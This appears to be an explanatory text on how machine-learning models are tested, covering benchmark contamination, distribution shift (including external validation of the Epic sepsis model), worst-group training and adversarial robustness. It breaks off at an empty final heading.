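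Princeton University notes that nobody could have found the civil war errors by reading the papers. Peer review and heavy citation are therefore weak evidence that a score is sound. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 that was cited more than 600 times before anyone found its leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form on which researchers must justify the split, the features and the choice of test cases. They tried it on the four civil war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every leak, but this was an easy test because they already knew the errors. Readers also can't verify the answers without the code and data.

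### Reuse of public test sets

A public test set can become a biased measure of performance even if every research team uses it correctly. Teams publish the methods that score well on it and build on each other's successes, so the field as a whole uses the test set to choose models. This creates the same selection bias as when a single project chooses models by their test scores, but it builds up across many teams and years.

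The main problem with reusing test data is that researchers adjust their models after seeing earlier scores, which breaks a guarantee that holds for models fixed in advance. If researchers fixed even 1,000 models in advance and tested them all on the same 50,000 cases, a bound like the countable-hypothesis one would put every measured error rate within about one percentage point of the true one, with 95% probability.

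By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures for years. To measure the effect of this reuse, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could and tested existing models on the new pictures (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and improvements in accuracy on the old pictures came with at least as large improvements on the new ones.

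On one reassuring reading, the public test set remained a good guide to which model was better, despite years of reuse. If reuse had fitted models to accidents of the old pictures, the later models should have lost more accuracy than the earlier ones, and much of their apparent progress should have disappeared, but neither happened.

The result can also be read as evidence that the published accuracy was a poor guide to performance on pictures outside the original set. A buyer who relied on it would have seen lower accuracy even on new pictures that experts had collected to match the originals. Recht and colleagues thought accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder, not because researchers had reused the old ones too often.

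Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced much of the fall to how the new pictures were selected. Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets on how often people agreed that a picture showed its labelled class. They estimated this from a limited number of judgements per picture, so some pictures got a high estimate by luck and were harder than they appeared. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall unexplained. This weakens the pessimistic reading, but the finding that the models' ranking was stable still holds. The result comes from one well-studied, fairly large test set, and the problem could be much worse with a small test set and heavily tuned models.

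### Contamination of language-model benchmarks

Developers train language models on vast amounts of web text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing models. When it does, the model has been trained on its test data, a form of leakage called contamination. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks.

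A developer can search the training text for the test questions, but this easily misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders usually don't have the training text, so they compare a model's score on the public questions with its score on questions it can't have seen.

The cleanest way to check for contamination is to use questions written after the model's training data were collected. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems came out. They found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition that developers often use as a benchmark. The best models still did well on harder competitions from 2025, so contamination inflated some scores but did not account for all of the models' ability.

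A model may score lower on fresh questions only because they are harder. Suppose a model scores 80% on old questions and 60% on new ones, while an earlier model, trained before anyone published either set, scores 50% and 45%. The new questions seem to be about 5 points harder, which leaves 15 points that could be due to contamination. This subtraction assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model is much stronger. A new question can also closely resemble an old one that is already on the web, which would hide contamination. Once the new questions are public, they can end up in the next model's training data.

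Testers can instead rewrite the old questions with new names and numbers, which takes little work and keeps the difficulty about the same. A model that has memorised only the final answer will then fail, but one that has memorised the steps of the solution can apply them to the new numbers, so the test misses part of the contamination.

Deeper rewriting has the opposite weakness, because it can also make the problems harder. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from a public mathematics benchmark and changed each one slightly so that the original method of solution no longer worked. The accuracy of o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell by about 16 percentage points. Some models applied the familiar method without checking whether it still fitted. But the fall can't serve as an estimate of contamination, because the changed problems were also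 harder, and a person who had never seen the originals might do worse on them too.

| Method | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|
| Searching the training text | Paraphrases and translations, and any text the searcher can't obtain |
| Fresh questions | Close resemblance to old questions, and differences in difficulty |
| Old questions with new names and numbers | Memorised methods of solution |
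| Old questions that need a new method | The difference between memorisation and greater difficulty |

Buyers choosing a model often benefit more from avoiding contamination than from measuring it. They can test how well a model does their own work by using a private set of questions drawn from that work, provided that they keep the answers secret and don't use the set to choose between dozens of variants. Sending the questions to a developer's service may also reveal them, so buyers need to know whether the developer stores inputs or trains on them.

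## Testing a model on data that differ from its training data

A private test set drawn from a buyer's own work reflects that work as it was when the buyer collected the questions. Later, the buyer will use the model with new patients, equipment and routines, and other organisations may adopt it. Testing how well it performs in those settings requires data from them, or the closest substitute available.

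### Kinds of distribution shift

| What changes | What stays the same | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The chance of each answer for a given input | A clinic photographs retinas with a camera that is missing from the training data |
| The class frequencies | What the cases in each class look like | A model trained where 7% of patients develop sepsis moves to a hospital where 2% do |
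| The relation between input and answer | Possibly the inputs and the class frequencies | One hospital orders kidney tests at night only for worrying patients, while another tests everyone at night |

A change in class frequencies can affect how many of a model's alarms are correct, even if its error rates within each class stay the same. Suppose a model detects 60% of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and raises false alarms for 10% of patients without it. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, 31% of the alarms are correct, but in one where 2% do, only 11% are correct.

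A change in the relation between inputs and outcome is harder for a model to handle. A model that had learned the true link between retina and disease might still work with a new camera, but a rule that treats night-time tests as a warning sign is wrong at a hospital that tests everyone. Real changes often combine all of these types.

### Why splitting the original data is not enough

Two models that agree on every input in the original data get the same score on any split of those data, however much they differ elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. In their model, an infected person passes the disease to β others a day at the start, when nearly everyone can still catch it, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early infections therefore grow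 at a daily rate of β − 1/D. Many pairs of values give the same growth, but the model's equations then lead to very different peaks:

| β | D | Early growth rate per day | Largest share of people infected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 days | 0.10 | 1.5% |
| 0.30 | 5 days | 0.10 | 6.3% |
| 0.15 | 20 days | 0.10 | 30% |

With data from only the first few weeks, all three versions will score about equally well whether an analyst holds out random days or the latest days. In the simulation, the arbitrary starting value of D determined which version the fit produced. Only later data, or outside knowledge such as how long patients stay infectious, could show which version is correct.

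Splitting the data by hospital or by year has the same limit, because it can only test the model on differences already present in the data. If all the hospitals used the same camera, no split can show how well the model will work on images from a different one.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

Some shortcuts carry information that nothing else in the input provides. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious ones. The doctor may have known something that the photograph doesn't show, so the model with the lowest error on those photographs has to use the ink. Every well-trained model will therefore rely on the ink, and removing that reliance will raise the error on held-out data from the same source.

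Often, though, the input contains enough information without the shortcut, and models that use it score no better than models that don't. The problem is then underspecified: many models have the same held-out error but behave differently in use, and which one the developer gets depends on chance during training. Removing the shortcut may then leave the held-out score unchanged. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. In a preliminary test, they removed the time stamps from its inputs, and its held-out score stayed the same.

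### Models that differ only in a random seed

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only a minor detail, usually the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They checked that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the held-out score does not measure.

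For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another 300 million pictures. The stress tests used degraded versions of the ImageNet pictures and ObjectNet, a collection of pictures showing familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

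| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of ResNet-50 copies trained with different random seeds varied about 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and their scores on ordinary pictures did not predict which copies would do best on pixelated ones. However, pixelation lowered scores by 56 points on average, and a favourable seed recovered only a few of those points, so most of the loss in this experiment did not depend on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues reply that changing the seed produces only a few of the possible models that do equally well on ordinary pictures, and that their method therefore understates the problem.

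Similar scores can also hide different answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and on 51% of ObjectNet pictures.

The medical tests gave mixed evidence. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set, and the difference was too large for the smaller sample to explain. Ten copies of a skin-disease model varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the result for one of the two types that stood out. For the kidney model, D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the copies differed more from one another. Two copies that differed only in their seed changed their decisions in response to these changes, mostly for different patients or at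 different times.

Their language tests show most clearly that a shortcut can be optional. They trained 100 models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then measured how closely each model's guesses about "he" and "she" followed the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models and was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

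### Searching for rival models

Training with a new random seed produces a different model only by chance. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) instead train several networks together and penalise any two that respond to the same small changes in the input. They also penalise responses to changes that never occur in natural pictures, because otherwise the networks could avoid the first penalty by each relying on a few isolated pixels.

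They tried this on pictures made of four tiles, including a handwritten digit, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one tile was enough to determine the answer. A network trained in the ordinary way was almost perfect when the digit was informative, but no better than guessing when only another tile was informative. With the penalties and some further training, eight networks together learned to use all four tiles about as well as networks trained on each tile's own test conditions.

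Finding such rivals proves that the data and the type of model don't determine a single solution, but not that any particular model is wrong. Teney and colleagues say that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent. A search that finds no rivals proves little, since it covers only one type of model and one definition of "different".

The search also doesn't identify which of its models will work best at a new hospital. On images of tissue that might contain tumours, ordinary training reached 68.4% accuracy at hospitals outside the training data, and the best model from the search reached 82.5%. But Teney and colleagues used labelled images from those hospitals to pick that model, and the best model for one set of new hospitals was typically not the best for another. They found that the models' accuracy on 1% of the new hospitals' images, fewer than 1,000, predicted their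 accuracy on the rest almost perfectly. A hospital choosing between models may therefore learn more from labelling a few hundred of its own cases than from any further analysis of the original data.

### A sepsis model at outside hospitals

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a source that its developer did not use. The Epic Sepsis Model shows what this can uncover. Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released this logistic regression model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, all with the same fixed weights.

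In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Its AUC was 0.63, which they call substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but detected only 33% of sepsis cases, missing 1,709 of 2,552. It also raised alerts for 17% of patients without sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Of the patients with sepsis, just 183 had been flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics promptly.

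Distribution shift is only one possible reason for the gap. A member of the team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, a University of Michigan research institute. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Like the blood-pressure drugs, these may be a leak, because a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis.

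*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external validations of the model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A single external validation would therefore have been a poor guide to the model's performance at another hospital.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, is trained on each hospital's own data, and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) then tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. To make the systems comparable, they set each one's alert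 threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score needed for an alert | False alarm rate | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

This time the results were consistent with the developer's figures, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. But a hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold would detect far fewer than 60% of its cases.

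The study's headline figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the detection rate there from 60% to about 42%.

The AUCs in the table also treat each visit or stay as one case, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues tested whether a single score above the threshold meant sepsis within the next 12 hours. On that measure, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 such scores to find one true case.

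### A test procedure

Someone deciding whether to use a model in a new place can proceed as follows.

1. **List the differences.** Write down how the place of use differs from the source of the training data, including equipment, staff routines, the mix of patients and the definition of the answer.
2. **Test on outside data.** Run the unchanged model on local cases, using only what was known when it would have made each prediction. Measure the detection rate and false alarm rate at the threshold that staff will use, as well as the AUC. This takes more data than one might expect. Where 2.2% of patients have sepsis, finding 100 cases requires about 4,500 patients, and a detection rate of 60% measured on 100 cases is still uncertain by about ten points either way.
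3. **Score subgroups.** Break the results down by hospital, equipment, age, sex and any group that the training data may have underrepresented. Small groups give noisy results. One skin type in D'Amour and colleagues' data had only 109 cases, enough to estimate an accuracy of 70% to within about nine points.
4. **Run stress tests.** Change something that should not affect the answer, such as the time stamp on a blood test, and count how many decisions change. If the developer can retrain the model, compare several seeds, since one copy's result may not hold for the next.
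5. **Monitor after release.** Let the model run silently first if possible, so that staff can compare its scores with what happened before anyone acts on them. Then keep checking the same figures.

Monitoring matters because a model that passed every test can deteriorate within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. The model may have become less accurate because the mix of patients had changed, or the alerts may have been accurate but the staff had no time for them. We can't tell which from the number of alerts alone.

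Monitoring is also harder because the model's alerts can influence the outcomes used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and the 2026 study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered both. Some alerts could therefore appear correct only because they led to those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new version's release, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

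### More varied data and local training

If a test reveals a problem, the most direct remedy is to collect data from more sources, but this breaks a shortcut only if the shortcut's link with the answer varies between those sources. More data doesn't guarantee stability either. BiT, which was trained on 300 million extra pictures, scored much higher on every stress test in the table, but its copies still differed from one another.

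Epic's second version instead trains on each hospital's own records. It performed better than the first, but Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, so it's unclear how much the local training helped. All four health systems in the study had trained the model locally, so the study can't show how it would perform without local training.

### Training for the worst-served group

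If a few training cases contradict a shortcut, a developer can give those cases more influence. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a data set of 4,795 pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, mostly on matching backgrounds. Only 56 showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network had an average accuracy of 97.3% on new pictures but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

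Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Worst-group training instead chooses the weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

where L_g is the average training loss in group g. Success would protect against any change in how common the groups are, because the error on a mixture of groups can't exceed the error on the worst one. It promises nothing about a group that is missing from the training data.

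This method can fail when a large network fits every training example. Once the loss is zero in every group, the largest group loss and any weighted average of the group losses are also zero, so counting each rare picture a hundred times doesn't change which perfect fits are best. The network had fitted its 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land perfectly, but hadn't learned a rule that worked for other pictures like them.

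Sagawa and colleagues therefore regularised so strongly that the network could no longer fit every training picture. For the bird pictures, they raised the squared penalty from the usual 0.0001 to 1. They also tried stopping training early, and repeated the experiments on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the rare group was blond men. The table gives accuracy on new data for the group on which the network did worst.

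| Data and regularisation | Ordinary training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, usual penalty | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Faces, usual penalty | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Faces, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Faces, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The results for the faces match the theory exactly, but on the birds, worst-group training helped somewhat even with the usual penalty. Strong regularisation on its own (middle column) made the worst group's accuracy much lower, because a network that can't fit every case fails on the rare ones first. The drop barely affected average accuracy, which fell from 97.3% to 95.7% on the birds.

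Simple reweighting also worked on pictures once Sagawa and colleagues had tuned the regularisation. Sampling every group at the same rate gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% for the birds, compared with 91.4% for worst-group training and 63.7% for ordinary training. On a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, however, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% for ordinary training, while worst-group training reached 77.7%. This is probably because some groups are harder to fit than others, and weights based only on group size can give those groups too little weight.

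Worst-group training lowered average accuracy on the birds from 97.0% to 93.5% in that comparison, and it requires someone to suspect the shortcut and label the groups before training.

Later work suggests that retraining the whole network may be unnecessary. In Teney and colleagues' tumour experiment, training new final layers, with the other weights fixed, produced the rise from 68.4% to 82.5%. The network had already extracted features that worked at the new hospitals, but its original final layer did not use them. Teney and colleagues cite similar findings from a 2022 study by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson. If this holds generally, a modest set of well-chosen cases could repair a model that would be expensive to retrain, although a shortcut built into the features would remain.

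### Recalibration

A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a risk of 30%, about 30% turn out to have the condition. When only the class frequencies have changed, a formula restores calibration:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here π is the share of patients with the condition in the training data, and π′ is the share where the model is now used. If a model trained at a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis estimates a patient's risk at 30%, the corrected risk at a hospital where 2% have sepsis is about 10%.

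If the inputs or their relation to the answer have also changed, the analyst must fit the correction to local cases. In D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease experiment, two copies of the model had nearly identical calibration on the four cameras used in training but differed markedly on a new camera, so a correction fitted to the original four could not have been right for both copies on the new one.

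Recalibration takes little work, but it normally keeps patients in the same order of risk and so leaves the AUC unchanged. After recalibration, a model with an AUC of 0.63 would give more accurate probabilities but would still be poor at distinguishing patients who have sepsis from those who don't.

### Whether accuracy inside and outside the source moves together

Some evidence suggests that the model with the best held-out score is also the best on other data, which would make choosing a model easy even when its accuracy there is unpredictable. When researchers repeated the collection of ImageNet pictures, models kept nearly the same order on the new ones. Teney and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Miller and colleagues that found a strong correlation in performance across data sources. BiT beat ResNet-50 by 10 points on ordinary pictures and by 26 on ObjectNet. The newer sepsis model, which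 had the better figures in Epic's own tests, also did better at all four health systems in 2026, though local training makes that weaker evidence.

However, D'Amour and colleagues found that their copies' held-out scores were a poor guide to their stress-test results. In a test on genetic data, they built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure in mainly British patients. The correlation between the models' errors on held-out British patients and on patients from other backgrounds was only 0.135. Teney and colleagues found no correlation in the tumour images, and concluded that a held-out score can't be trusted to choose a model for data from another source without further assumptions.

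Much of this conflict arises because the studies compared different sets of models. The copies of ResNet-50 differed on ordinary pictures by no more than chance would produce, so their ranking there was mostly noise and could predict little. Studies that find a strong correlation typically compare models of very different quality. The tumour result is harder to reconcile because Teney and colleagues trained their models to rely on different features, which ordinary development doesn't do. It shows that the correlation found among the models people usually build can fail for others.

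If one model beats another by ten points on held-out data, it is therefore reasonable to expect it to do better elsewhere too. A lead of a tenth of a point is too small to support that expectation, so anyone choosing between two such models needs labelled cases from the place where the model will be used.

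## Testing a model on small and worst-case changes to its inputs

Labelled cases from the place where a model is used show how well it performs under the distribution shift that happens to occur there. A tester can also take a case the model gets right, alter it slightly without changing the correct answer, and run the model again. The alteration may be a faint pattern of noise added to a picture, or different wording of the same question to a language model.

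### Average-case and worst-case tests

The tester can change an input at random or search for the change that causes the largest error. A successful search produces an adversarial example, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines as an input with a small but deliberately worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. The size of the change must be limited, because a large enough change can make a picture unrecognisable. A common rule is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε.

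A linear model shows how different the two tests can be. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results, and each input may change by 0.01. In the worst case, every change has the same sign as its weight, so together the changes raise the output by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the output typically moves by √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01.

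A random change's effect on the output would have to be 100 standard deviations from its mean to match the effect of the worst-case change, so no realistic number of random trials would find the worst case. The ratio of the worst-case effect to a typical random one is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with a picture's resolution.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested worst-case changes on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in the worst direction for the classifier, the error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable too because they behave almost linearly. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) rejects that explanation for networks, but the arithmetic for linear models holds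 even if the explanation is wrong.

### A penalty inside the loss

We can work out exactly what happens when someone trains a linear classifier on worst-case inputs. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of its score w·x + b. The usual loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), which is small when the score has the right sign and is far from zero. The worst permitted change moves the score in the wrong direction by εΣ|wⱼ|, so the loss becomes

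$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_j|w_j|\big)\Big)$$

The new term is the lasso's absolute penalty, placed inside the loss instead of added to it. Regularisation therefore addresses brittleness here, because a smaller sum of absolute weights limits how far any permitted change to the input can move the output.

The penalty here is inside the loss, whereas the ordinary lasso adds it to the loss. In the example with 10,000 inputs, εΣ|wⱼ| is 1. This raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.31 for a case with a score of zero, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for one that the classifier gets right by a margin of 5. The penalty therefore fades once the classifier is safely right, while the lasso keeps shrinking the weights. In a neural network for digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that even a weak penalty on the absolute values of the first layer's weights kept the training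 error above 5%, while training on altered digits worked well.

The right penalty also depends on how the change is limited. If the limit applies to the overall size of the change, √(Σδⱼ²), the worst movement in the output is that limit times √(Σwⱼ²), so the right penalty is closer to ridge. A model that relies on one input with a weight of 1 has the same sum of squared weights as the model with 10,000 small ones, but its sum of absolute weights is 1 instead of 100. Its worst movement is therefore 100 times smaller under a limit on each input, but the same under a limit on overall size.

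### Adversarial training

Neural networks have no such formula, so engineers search for damaging changes during training and train on what they find. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes this as an inner maximisation within an outer minimisation:

$$\min_\theta \; E\Big[\max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the change to one picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical version with a limit of 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range:

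1. Add a small random change to each training picture.
2. Calculate the direction in which each pixel must move to raise the loss, move it by 2/255, and cut back any total change above 8/255.
3. Repeat the second step until there have been ten moves.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, usually while also keeping the network accurate on the originals.

By one estimate, a ten-step search for worst-case changes makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Adding random noise takes less computation but hardly helps. After ordinary training, Goodfellow and colleagues' digit-recognition network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training with random changes of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

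### Why weak attacks made defences look sound

Even the 17.9% came from a quick, one-step search. No one can find the exact worst-case changes for a large network, and a failed search doesn't prove that no damaging change exists. Robust accuracy, the share of test cases that a model still gets right under attack, is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy against the worst-case changes.

Many searches for adversarial examples follow the gradient of the loss. A defence can make the gradient useless as a guide without removing the adversarial examples, so the search fails and the model looks more robust than it is. This misled researchers for years. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the nine recent defences it examined relied on this effect.

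The usual test is now AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four different searches and counts a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. The searches succeed on different pictures, so combining them finds more failures. If two searches each fool a model on 30% of pictures, and 10% of pictures are fooled by both, robust accuracy is 50%, whereas either search alone would give 70%. The settings are fixed, so the developer of a defence can't choose lenient ones.

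### What robustness costs in accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models on a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table covers the three groups of models tested with a limit on how much each pixel could change.

| Pictures | Limit per pixel | Robust models | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
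| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, since the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel could compare models with exactly the same design, the average loss of accuracy was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages also include early, weak defences. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the list gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right and 75.28% under attack.

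Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the best ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong and all errors are equally serious. The robust model then makes fewer errors only if attackers have altered more than about 7% of the pictures. A company whose images come from its own cameras would probably be worse off with the robust model. A service that screens uploads for fraud might benefit, especially if the errors attackers cause are more serious than others.

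### What more data and compute have bought

On CIFAR-10, large increases in training data have brought small gains in robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues added some 300 million artificial pictures from image generators to the real ones, and raised the record from about 71% to 73.71%. Better use of compute also helped. With the same compute as the previous record holder, they trained a network that had less than a third as many parameters and scored about one percentage point higher.

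The curves they fitted to their results level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times what their best model used, so the figure is a long extrapolation. They also found a reason to expect a ceiling. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best network. By the team's criteria, 727 of these pictures no longer showed the labelled object clearly, and some plainly showed something else. If people classified all the other test pictures correctly, their accuracy would be about 90%, matching the predicted ceiling. The panel was small, but the result suggests that the standard test counts some reasonable answers as errors. Without the 727 pictures, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

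On ImageNet, larger networks and datasets have helped more. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) raised the record for robust accuracy by 11.4 points in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by training a large network on a web-scale image dataset. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports a robust accuracy of 71.54%.

All these scores apply only to changes within the stated limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an experiment in which shifting the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images, without changing their brightness, cut a network's accuracy to below 10%.

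Robustness also does not mean that a network categorises images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of four robust ImageNet networks disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time, but the design nearly guarantees this result, because exactly one network of each pair must match any given choice. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

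### New numbers in old questions

Text has no natural equivalent of a limit on how much each pixel in an image can change. For ordinary tasks, testers usually write new versions of a question and average the model's results across them, which measures average-case performance.

GSM-Symbolic tests language models on 100 school mathematics problems, each rewritten in 50 versions with different names and numbers. The paper that introduced it reported lower accuracy on the new versions for all 25 models tried, and concluded that the models weren't really reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of those models, all with openly available weights. Only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, though that is more than the one or so expected by chance. The new versions also contained larger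 numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that language models in general fail when the numbers change, though some of these models do get worse. A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model is stable, because accuracy on 100 original questions is uncertain by several percentage points. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports a drop in accuracy on the same problems for every newer model it tested, but larger numbers could explain part of that drop too.

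### Reworded questions

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording school science questions lowered the accuracy of two language models by 6 to 10 points. Both models had only about 7 billion parameters, and a careless rewording can make a question harder, so these figures are a poor guide to leading models in 2026.

Tests of newer models have found smaller effects, although the most comparable ones measure behaviour rather than accuracy. *PersistBench* (2026) counts how often models misuse stored information about a user. On 50 reworded items from one category, the failure rate fell from 36% to 34% (one item) for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and rose from 68% to 76% (four items) for Gemini 3 Pro. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts about which of several problems to deal with first, ran each four times, and found no reliable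 shift in the choices of four models.

Individual answers can differ even when average scores are similar, as they did for networks trained with different random seeds. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a test of models that judge how well a robot has done a task, found that some models with higher average accuracy changed their verdicts more when given equivalent instructions. A tester should therefore count changed answers as well as compare averages.

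Counts of answers that change after rewording need a baseline, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right on any run. Two runs with identical wording will differ in correctness on 32% of questions on average. A tester who ran the original and reworded versions once each could mistakenly attribute all of those differences to the wording.

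### Repeated runs

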